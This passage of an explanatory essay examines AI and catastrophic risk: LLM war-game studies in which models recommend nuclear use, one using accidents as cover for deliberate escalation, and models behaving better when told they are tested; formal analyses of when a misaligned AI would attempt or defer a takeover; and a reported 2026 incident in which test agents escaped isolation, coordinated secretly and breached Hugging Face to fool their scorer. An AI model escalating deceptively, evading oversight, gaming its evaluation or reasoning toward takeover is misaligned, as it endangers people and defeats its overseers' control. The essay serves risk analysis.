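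The term now covers any worsening of a conflict that the people who caused it did not expect. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, use narrower labels from the scholar James Johnson. They call escalation inadvertent when leaders act on incorrect information, accidental when human and technical failures lead to a launch without a proper decision, and catalytic when a third party provokes it, for instance by hacking a country's warning systems.

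A false warning is the simplest route to escalation, since a government may respond to an attack that never happened. A misread signal can have the same effect. If a country moves its missiles out of their bases to protect them, its rival may mistake this for preparation to launch. Pressure to act first makes both errors more dangerous. A government that expects to lose most of its missiles in a surprise attack has little time to check a warning, and its own hurried preparations may alarm the other side.

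Automated systems could leave even less time. Suppose that two countries' systems answer every attack with one 20% larger. After ten replies, the attacks are about six times as large as the first (1.2^10 = 6.2). If each reply takes a day, the two governments have ten days in which to talk. If each takes a minute, they have ten minutes, which is too short for most leaders to begin talking. If each reply were instead 20% smaller, the attacks would shrink to about a tenth of their original size after ten replies, at either speed. Automation is therefore most dangerous when the rule for replying makes each attack larger and nobody has time to change it.

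Something similar happened in US financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs helped drive share prices down sharply within minutes. The fall ended soon after an exchange's software halted trading in one important contract for five seconds, but hostile armies have no shared system that could impose a pause on both sides.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental ballistic missiles at the Soviet Union. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the warning was false. The system's satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) cites the incident as an example of the false alarms that worry nuclear analysts who study AI.

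Petrov doubted the warning because he expected a real surprise attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He could therefore check the warning against something other than the satellites, whereas the reviewers at Minab all relied on the same outdated record. Dismissing the warning still took some nerve, because relations with Washington were very bad and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people.

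Some invented figures show why his doubts were reasonable. Suppose that a warning system never misses a real attack but gives one false alarm a year, and that in peacetime a real attack comes once in 1,000 years. Only about one alarm in 1,000 is then real. In a crisis so severe that attacks come at a rate of one every ten years, about one alarm in 11 is real:

0.1 / (0.1 + 1) = 9%

The same alarm from the same equipment is now about 90 times as likely to be real, so an officer has much less reason to ignore it.

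An AI warning system that gave only one false alarm every ten years would be a great improvement. Chatham House points out that better warning systems could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. But in peacetime, about 99% of its alarms would still be false, and an officer who had not seen one for years might find the next very convincing. Research on automation supports this worry. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people over-trusted constantly accurate automation more often than automation whose accuracy varied.

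### Language models as national leaders

Language models could be quite aggressive in early simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models such as GPT-4 run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action. All five models showed some escalation, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a US-China war game that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. Companies have long since replaced the models in both studies.

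*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more detailed simulation, run at King's College London, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale up to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions in words. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident or an unauthorised act, and only that player learned that it was unintended.

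The table shows how often each model reached or exceeded a given level. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic ones threaten the enemy's homeland.

| Level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts, threats or demonstrations | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
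| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and 76% of games reached the level of strategic threats. Both players made nuclear threats or displays in 95% of games as well, which is the figure reported in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives lower figures of about 75% for tactical use and about half for strategic threats. It may have counted players instead of games, since averaging the three models' rates in the table gives 76% for tactical use and 43% for strategic threats.

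All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly or considerably lower level, and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. The simulation imposed accidents on the models in 86% of games. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, nevertheless treats this figure as evidence that the models chose more force than their own reasoning supported.

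No model ever chose any of the eight options for accommodation or withdrawal, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but nuclear threats and attacks seldom persuaded them to do so. Opponents backed down after 25% of nuclear-level actions, and after only 18% of those that reached tactical use.

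The models usually predicted each other fairly well. On Payne's scale, Claude's predictions missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But when they underestimated an opponent, their average misses ranged from 135 to 179 points. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

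In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four against other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its plays. It won six of eight games when there was a deadline, and used the weapons every time. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 prefer restraint, but that the prospect of certain defeat could override this preference. He could not inspect that training, and the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

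The rules favoured escalation too. Every game had a winner, and a player that held back while its opponent advanced usually lost. Real leaders can value survival, money or a peaceful border above winning. There were only 21 games, so a few unusual ones could change a model's record considerably.

### Asking for a single decision

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark tests models with multiple-choice questions instead of games. It comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, which announced it in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026). *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. Eight models answered each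 prompt five times.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

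The answers were often inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. For DeepSeek, this figure was 42%. A leader who saw only one answer would not know that the model might recommend the opposite next time.

Models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Telling a model that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was possible had a smaller effect, raising the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries bias, since some countries do threaten early nuclear use.

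The benchmark has no human answers for comparison. It also leaves out much of what diplomats do in a crisis, such as consulting allies, sending a private message or asking for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) changed only the language of the prompt. Nine models advised Alpha, an imaginary nuclear power competing for resources with Beta, which had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Touchent scripted nine rounds of rising tension, and the model chose Alpha's action in the tenth and final round. The prompt told the model to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Each model faced three situations (Alpha losing, level or far ahead) 30 times in each of four languages.

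The table gives the share of runs in which five of the models launched a nuclear attack, first in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | Alpha losing | Alpha level | Alpha far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10%, 0% | 33%, 0% | 7%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
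| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

The other four models launched in most runs whatever the language. Switching away from English did not always reduce launches. When Alpha was far ahead, Gemini Pro's launch rate rose from 53% in English to 100% in French and Portuguese.

Touchent then tried to find out why Japanese made a difference. Given an English prompt and told to reason in English, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs where Alpha was far ahead. When told to reason in Japanese instead, with the same prompt, it launched in 37%. Its Japanese reasoning often brought up moral duty and civilian deaths, which the prompt did not mention. This may be because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims. Claude Opus 4.6 had translated the prompts, so differences in wording may have affected the main results, but not this comparison, which used the same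 English prompt throughout.

GPT-5.2 was tested in all three studies, which allows a rough comparison. It launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs and used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its plays in Payne's games, but it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to the benchmark's escalation questions. Its settings differed between studies, but the gap is so wide that most of it presumably comes from the tasks. Touchent told the model to win against an enemy that could not hit back, whereas in the benchmark it only had to give a recommendation and was not playing for a score.

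### Whether more capable models escalate less

Escalation does not rise or fall steadily with capability in these studies. Of the three Claude models Touchent tested, Haiku is the smallest and Opus the largest. In English, when the two sides were level, Haiku launched in 33% of runs, Sonnet in 93% and Opus in none. When Alpha was losing, Opus launched almost as often as Sonnet, and Haiku launched far less often than either.

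Better reasoning alone does not seem to prevent escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. In that study, stronger reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. But Claude Opus 4.7, one of the stronger models of its time, escalated the least of eight models in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulation of a dispute over Greenland.

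A model's training may affect how much it escalates more than its ability does. Of the five models in the 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4-Base escalated the most and was the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers. The ordinary GPT-4 had much the same underlying knowledge but escalated less. Comparisons between newer models are harder to interpret because companies change a model's training and ability at the same time.

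Greater ability could also make a model either more or less likely to escalate, because a better strategist may realise sooner that a war would be ruinous or that escalation will win. In Payne's games without deadlines, Claude won all six of its games against other models, largely by escalating further than its opponents would, while the more cautious GPT-5.2 won none. A more capable model given the same goal might well have escalated as Claude did. None of these studies includes GPT-6 Astra or its successors, so they give little direct evidence about the best current models.

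### How far simulations apply to a real crisis

A model may respond differently in a simulated crisis because nobody dies in one. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. In half of the 12,800 trials, he added a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. This sentence lowered average willingness from about 21 to 7, with a drop in every model. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 when it was included.

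If models behave better when they know someone is testing them, ordinary safety tests could understate the danger. But simulations could also overstate it. Touchent presented the nuclear decision as a board game partly because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. A model that destroys Beta in the game might still refuse to help a general launch a real nuclear strike. It is hard to say which error is larger.

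War games with human players have the same weakness, yet governments have learned from them. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. It shocked the participants and helped move US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. The game revealed a flaw in war plans without having to predict a real war. Simulations with AI can likewise reveal that a model gives dangerous advice, even if they cannot show how often it would do so in practice.

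Critics also object that the prompt largely determines the result. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a war game between two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The AI players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives may matter more than a model's disposition, though they acknowledge that they ran each version only a few times. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, prefer the explanation that models learn from writing full of coercion and nuclear strategy, which League and Dawson say they cannot rule out.

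Prompts and model settings can also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with one small model, Mistral-7B. Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, cut the score by up to 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

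Their results are encouraging for someone who wants a cautious adviser and has time to write a good prompt. In a real crisis, though, a staff officer is likely to write the prompt in a hurry. It will probably mention a deadline, a goal and an enemy, much like the prompts that produced the most nuclear use. If a few words can make a model much safer, the officer could also make it much more dangerous without noticing.

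The last major objection is that leaders keep the final say. According to Jensen and colleagues, all nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises make it less likely that a model will ever launch a missile, but they do not cover the warnings, intelligence summaries and lists of options that people use to make those decisions. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher quoted by Jacobs, expects military planners to have stronger incentives to rely on AI when time is very short.

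People may resist bad advice better than some critics fear. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft within seven or ten seconds. The cadets then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. They over-relied on AI less than members of the public of similar age and education did. They were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when told that the source had been extensively tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it.

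Identifying an aircraft is much simpler than deciding whether a rival is preparing for war, and the cadets could check each picture against a guide. A president who receives a single recommendation may have nothing to check it against. People can also go wrong by rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues say that before the *Vincennes* shootdown, the ship's combat system correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode the system.

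### What keeps a war regional

Wars usually stay regional because the governments involved have limited aims and can recognise each other's limits. During the Korean War, American and Chinese troops fought each other for more than two years, but the United States largely refrained from bombing China, and the Soviet Union sent pilots but kept their role secret. Washington knew about the pilots and said little, since publicity would have created pressure to respond. An AI system that treated every hidden Soviet pilot as a reason to retaliate would have failed to account for how the secrecy helped keep the war limited.

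Nuclear weapons help preserve such limits because leaders fear the consequences of crossing them, but they also make any failure far worse. According to Maas and colleagues, the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed at least 140,000 and 74,000 people, a combined toll within the range of an intermediate-scale catastrophe. A single modern weapon could also kill hundreds of thousands. If dozens were used, the harm would probably spread beyond the region. Maas and colleagues cite research suggesting that smoke from 100 bombs dropped on cities and industrial areas could damage harvests worldwide and put as many as two billion people at risk of starvation, though some scientists dispute the models behind this research.

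It is unclear how often a nuclear war would stop after the first few weapons. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that nuclear use in AI simulations usually remained limited and aimed at military targets. Stalemates, pauses and bargaining were more common than decisive victories. Payne's models also treated tactical use and all-out war as very different steps. However, Proud Prophet, a war game with human players, ended in all-out nuclear war. Even if most nuclear wars stayed small, the rare large ones would account for most of the expected deaths, so the usual outcome is only partly reassuring.

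Alliances can spread a war beyond its region even if no one uses a nuclear weapon. If a stray missile kills soldiers from a third country, allies that have promised to defend that country may join the war even if they think the strike was a mistake. Their other allies and their enemies are watching whether they keep their promises. Such promises can also prevent wars by deterring attacks. The Greenland simulation offers limited evidence on how AI models handle alliances. Framing its scenario around coercion raised the rate of escalatory actions across the eight models from 10.7% to 28.6%. But the scenario concerned pressure between allies, so it does not show whether a model would advise a country to join an ally's war.

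A government that cannot communicate has trouble explaining an accident or offering a ceasefire. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an important message from the Soviet leader took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in readable form. The two governments set up a direct line the following year. Loss of contact was even more dangerous under a Soviet system called Perimeter. Maas and colleagues explain that it could launch the country's nuclear weapons semi-automatically if it had been switched on in a crisis, its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack, and it lost touch with the Kremlin. A few people remained involved, but a broken link combined with a false reading could have brought them close to a launch.

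Working communications help only if someone uses them honestly. When an accident raised the level of force in Payne's games, the player responsible could have tried to explain it to its opponent. Claude sometimes reasoned instead that, because its opponent did not know about the accident, it could use the accident as cover for a deliberate escalation.

### How much authority the AI needs

An AI system's advice can affect a military crisis even if the system has no control over weapons. For this to happen, the advice must reach a leader who might act differently because of it, and there must be too little time or independent evidence for anyone to catch the system's mistakes. In 1983, the Soviet warning satellites could not launch missiles, but if Petrov had reported their false warning as genuine, the leaders who could order a launch would have had only minutes to decide.

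Invented figures make it easier to see how much influence such advice could have. Suppose that a leader without AI would escalate in 5% of crises. An AI adviser recommends force in 20% of crises, after which she escalates in 15% of cases. When it advises restraint, she escalates in 4%:

20% × 15% + 80% × 4% = 6.2%

The AI adviser raises the overall chance of escalation from 5% to 6.2%, although the human decision-maker rejects most of its recommendations to use force. If its advice to hold back were more persuasive, so that she escalated in only 2% of the cases where it gave that advice, the overall chance would be 4.6%, lower than without the adviser. Simulations measure how often a model recommends force, but rarely how much its advice changes human decisions in either direction. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether AI advisers would make war more likely.

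Giving an AI system more authority leaves people fewer chances to correct its errors. If a system only sorts sensor readings, an analyst, a commander and a political leader can still question its output, provided they have other information. A system that drafts the list of options can have more influence, because a leader may never learn that it left out a telephone call to the other side. An automatic air-defence or cyber system can fire or retaliate before any of these people knows there is a problem. Even if that is the only action it is authorised to take, it can turn a false reading into a real attack, and the other side would then have to decide whether the attack was deliberate.

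## Systems that can do great damage but cannot take control

People play a large part in most of the catastrophes described so far, as attackers, officers or political leaders. A misaligned AI system acting alone has no such help. In the intermediate capability range, it can cause mass harm but would fail if it tried to take control. The danger depends on how long AI stays in that range, and on whether a system that cannot yet take control would act anyway or wait until it could.

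### The narrow-range argument

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, asked other researchers how an AI system might frighten the world without destroying it. His example was a system about as clever as a very smart politician, which escapes, sets out to conquer the world and gets no further than North Korea before people stop it. He thought such events were unlikely, for reasons that come down to five premises:

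- Below a certain level of ability, a misaligned system cannot do enough damage to scare people.
- Above some higher level, it would succeed if it tried to take over.
- The two levels are very close together.
- A system between them would probably realise where it stood.
- It would then wait for better odds instead of risking failure.

If all five premises hold, the world will probably get no warning of this kind. The fifth relies on two more that Kokotajlo did not spell out. The system must have aims that a takeover would serve, and it must expect to still exist and have those aims when a takeover is more likely to succeed.

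The conclusion also depends on how much alarm an event must cause to count as a warning shot. Kokotajlo later specified that a warning shot should change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who currently dismiss existential risk from AI. That is far more demanding than the definition used here, which requires only a sharp rise in concern. An AI system could kill 10,000 people without meeting Kokotajlo's definition if most sceptics blamed the company that ran the system. The range of ability that produces warning shots by his definition could therefore be narrow even if the range that produces intermediate-scale catastrophes is wide.

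### Why damage is easier than takeover

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied that the range might be narrow if the system had to seize a country, but not if it only had to kill or scare many people. He asked whether Kokotajlo thought the argument was true of humans. It clearly isn't if killing thousands is enough, since the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people with no prospect of ruling the United States.

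Kokotajlo largely accepted this. He agreed that many people are able and willing to do evil things, and said the real disagreement was about how persuasive an event had to be. He had been thinking of events that would convince half of the sceptics, while Christiano's examples might convince a tenth. He also agreed that a series of smaller incidents could be as persuasive as one large one, and was much more likely.

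Damage and takeover also require different abilities. To kill thousands of people, a system might need only one outstanding skill and one poorly protected target. To take over, it would have to defeat or deceive governments, armies and other AI systems, and then keep its own hardware powered and repaired for years. The range can start very low if an operator puts a weak system in charge of something dangerous, as with the water-treatment program. Its upper edge rises as society's defences improve, and falls if governments hand so much work to AI that a takeover needs little force.

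Christiano's other objection was about motives. He expected AI systems to fail in many ways that look like malice, such as AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting, with some of them trying to cover it up. He gave only a 10% to 20% chance that misaligned systems would be so united in wanting to take over the world that the only frightening thing people would see is a failed takeover attempt.

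He also predicted that developers would gradually eliminate the systems that fail visibly, until only the patient ones were left. Suppose that 90 out of 100 misaligned systems act rashly and 10 wait. If developers catch and correct 80% of the rash systems but only 10% of the patient ones, 18 rash and 9 patient systems remain. The patient share has risen from 10% to 33%, even though the total has fallen from 100 to 27. A quiet year after a run of incidents could therefore mean that developers have fixed the problem, or that they have corrected only the rash systems.

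### Systems that misjudge their position

The fourth premise requires a system to know how strong it is. In another reply on the same page, a commenter suggested that a system might not understand that it is a program running on particular machines, so it could do great harm and then destroy the data centre it depends on. The commenter gave a 2% to 10% chance that a warning shot would happen this way. Kokotajlo doubted that such a system would get far enough to scare anyone, since a system that confused about itself might well fail earlier.

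A system may also have no reason to wait. Hobson (2020), in *Comment on 'What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?'*, imagined an extremely capable system that cares only about damaging its own computer case within the next hour. Taking over the world would take too long, so it hacks a nuclear weapon and aims it at itself. The example is deliberately absurd, but it shows a gap in the second premise. A system above the intermediate range, strong enough to take over, might cause a regional disaster instead because a takeover would not serve its aims.

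A system may attack too early if it learns to do great damage before it learns to judge its chances of success, but it will wait if it learns to judge them first. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a 2026 essay, argues that premature attempts have become more plausible because AI abilities are uneven. A model can be superb at one task and poor at another, so it may overestimate its chances or overlook an obvious obstacle. The essay also points out that companies often retrain and replace models, which may leave a model little time to carry out a long plan.

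The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about advanced AI, agrees that much weaker systems could cause disasters, but does not expect a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human, to fail in an attempt to take control. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that "superintelligences don't give warning shots" and would not make a clumsy mistake that lets people shut them down at the last second. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that danger does not grow in proportion to ability, so a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence will not destroy a tenth of the planet.

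This position is compatible with intermediate-scale catastrophes, because it implies little about how much harm the weaker systems will do first. On this view, the system responsible for such a catastrophe would probably be so much weaker than a superintelligence that people could reasonably dispute whether the disaster was any evidence of what a superintelligence would do.

Critics of the narrow-range argument reply that the first takeover attempt will come from whichever system most overestimates its chances, so the average system's judgement hardly matters. Suppose that 100 misaligned systems each estimate how long they must prepare before a takeover is likely to succeed. The correct answer is ten years, and their estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two. The lowest of the 100 estimates will typically be about five years. With only three systems, the lowest will typically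 be a little over eight years. The first attempt is therefore likely to be more premature when there are more systems.

The example assumes that each system makes its own mistakes. But a company may run thousands of copies of one model, and they might all overestimate or underestimate their odds. A thousand copies could then provide little more than one independent estimate. If that estimate is too optimistic, all the copies might act at once, which would do more damage than one confused system. Models from different companies may share errors too, because they learn from much of the same text.

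Researchers also disagree about how rational the relevant systems will be. In the comments on *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay about the same decision, one reader expected any system with more than about a 5% chance of taking over to think quite rationally. Another replied that a system could model the world well without reasoning well about its own values and future versions, since its training might never have tested that reasoning. Current models are similarly uneven in other areas, which makes the second view fairly plausible.

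### The decision to wait or act

A simple calculation shows when waiting pays. Suppose that a successful takeover is worth 1 to the system, and that failing, or losing its chance because someone replaces it, is worth 0. It acts now if

p(now) > q × p(later)

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and q is the chance that the system survives unchanged until the later date. If its odds are 1% now and 50% later, waiting is worth 0.5q, so it waits unless q is below 2%. A system that expects its odds to improve this much would have to be nearly certain of losing its chance before it gambled.

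This favours the narrow-range argument, but q can fall quickly. If there is a 20% chance each month that the developer retrains or replaces the system, its chance of surviving n months is 0.8^n, which is 2.3% after 17 months and 1.8% after 18. The system waits if better odds are 17 months away, but if they are 18 months away it acts now, despite a 99% chance of failure.

*Can the AI afford to wait?* adds that training may unintentionally change a system's aims. For a system with one strange goal, a successor with a different strange goal could be as bad as no successor at all. In the essay, the system weighs this "goal decay" against the better odds it would gain by waiting. If its aims drift slowly while its abilities grow fast, it waits. It can wait much longer if it can influence its own training to protect its aims, and the essay treats whether it can do so as one of the main uncertainties.

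A replacement can also be better than nothing. Suppose that q is only 1%, but that a successor's takeover would be worth 10% as much to the system as its own. Waiting is now worth

50% × (1% + 99% × 10%) = 5.5%

so it waits, although it almost certainly won't be the one to benefit. *Preparing for a warning shot* raises a stronger version of this possibility, in which a model is confident that it can pass its aims on to the next generation. But there is no obvious reason why a model should care about a successor with different aims, and if it doesn't, frequent replacement pushes it towards acting early.

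Rival systems have a similar effect. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* suggested that an AI with a 10% chance of success might try anyway because it expects more powerful AIs to follow. The table compares this case with the others using invented figures, in which each system has a 1% chance of success now and a 50% chance later if it lasts that long.

| Situation | Value of waiting | Better choice |
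|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of surviving unchanged | 80% × 50% = 40% | Wait |
| 1% chance of surviving unchanged | 1% × 50% = 0.5% | Act now |
| 1% chance, but a successor's takeover is worth a tenth as much | 5.5% | Wait |
| 10% chance of surviving, no rivals | 10% × 50% = 5% | Wait |
| 10% chance of surviving, and a 10% chance that no rival wins first | 10% × 10% × 50% = 0.5% | Act now |

In all these cases the system gets nothing unless it takes over. But if ordinary work under human control is worth 0.3 to it, it has no reason to try until its odds exceed 30%. If that work is worth 0.6, even a 50% chance is too low. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues more generally that a takeover is rational only if a system's overall incentives favour it. A reader of *Can the AI afford to wait?* suggested that a weaker system might prefer to trade with people, ask for legal rights,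 or argue openly for its values and hope that its writings outlast it.

A tolerable status quo makes a system more patient only if the system expects to benefit from it. If the system expects developers to delete it next week, the status quo's value of 0.3 falls to almost nothing, unless the system cares about something that will continue without it, such as a research project or a promised donation. It therefore matters whether a system believes people's promises. Lying to models in tests could make later promises less credible, though nobody knows by how much.

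Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, sets out a fuller model of the choice between obedience and rebellion. A system earns a reward r in each period until people shut it down, which happens with probability p per period. It values each period's reward at γ times that of the period before. If it takes control, it pays a one-time cost C, and afterwards nobody can shut it down. Taking control pays if

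−C + γr / (1 − γ) > r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, the left side is 99r − C and the right side is about 50r. Taking control is therefore the better choice whenever C is below about 49r, even though the chance of a shutdown in any one period is small.

However, Saklakov assumes that every attempt succeeds, so no system in the model is ever in the intermediate range. Waiting also never benefits a system, because delay adds risk without improving its odds. The result changes greatly if attempts can fail. Suppose C is zero, an attempt succeeds with probability s, and failure means permanent shutdown. The system gains only if 99s exceeds 50, so it needs about a 51% chance of success. If people are certain to shut it down after the current period, it needs only about a 1% chance.

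Saklakov also argues that no stable peace is possible when a system loses nothing by rebelling, because people who foresee the rebellion will shut the system down first. When a rebellion could fail, people's fear of one can provoke it, because a system that expects to be shut down will accept much worse odds of success.

Replacing models often could therefore lower the risk of a global catastrophe and raise the risk of an intermediate-scale one. Fewer misaligned systems will survive until they are strong enough to take over, but those that exist in the meantime will have more reason to gamble while they are weak. This is probably a good trade-off as long as people can contain the failures, but the added risk is a reason to limit what a model can access in the weeks before it is retired.

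The calculation leaves out any goal smaller than a takeover, but Christiano's embezzlers and deserters have such goals and may achieve them. A system that causes a blackout to prevent its own shutdown might get everything it wanted. Whether a failed takeover attempt with a 1% chance of success was a mistake also depends on what the system's alternatives were.

### Time spent in the range

The number of disasters from this range depends on how long AI takes to pass through it:

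time in the range = width of the range / speed of progress

Suppose the leading models gain 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Nobody has located the intermediate range on this scale, so the widths used here are also hypothetical. The models would cross a 7-point range in six months, or in three months if they improved twice as fast. At the original speed, a 21-point range would take them a year and a half.

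The longer AI systems stay in this range, the more opportunities there are for accidents and rash decisions. Suppose that systems in the range would cause a catastrophe once every two years on average. The chance of at least one is then about 22% in six months and 12% in three months. Faster progress would make this kind of catastrophe less likely, but only by bringing systems capable of takeover sooner. Kokotajlo's third premise is in effect about the time AI spends in the range, which is the range's width divided by the speed of progress. If AI crossed a wide range in a month, there would be as little warning as if it took a month to cross a narrow one.

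Progress also comes in steps. If each new model scores 5 points more than the last and the range is 3 points wide, there is a 60% chance that a model lands inside it. Otherwise, a company would go directly from a model that cannot do mass harm to one that can take over. Large jumps between models thus strengthen the narrow-range argument even when average progress is steady.

These figures describe only the best model at any time. Older and cheaper models stay in use after the best ones have passed beyond the range, and models from slower companies enter it later. Systems in the range could therefore exist for years, provided that no stronger system takes control in the meantime. They would face stronger defences, because defenders would have the newer models.

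A single scale is also limited because two models with the same score could differ greatly in their ability to hack, plan or deceive. GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity suggests that it might be able to cause losses on the scale of NotPetya, but its rating for biological weapons is lower, and it may be well below the level needed to do great damage with them.

Capability also depends on how many systems work together. A thousand copies of a model that share discoveries can do things that no single copy can, and their combined ability can jump as soon as they find a way to communicate. A developer that tests one copy at a time could underestimate how far into the range the group is.

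### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to attack another company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model did most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale, played a smaller part. Both were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their capabilities.

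METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. They found that 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, had worked out how to exchange messages, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in less than a week. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had assumed a few agents had broken out separately.

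#### What the agents sought

Investigators found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn more about the test's automated scorer so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to obtain the answer to any task, but believed that the scorer would also check whether they had found it in the intended way. Early reports had described the motive as theft of the answers. Metz, in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, reported in July that the models had gone after secret information that they could use in the test.

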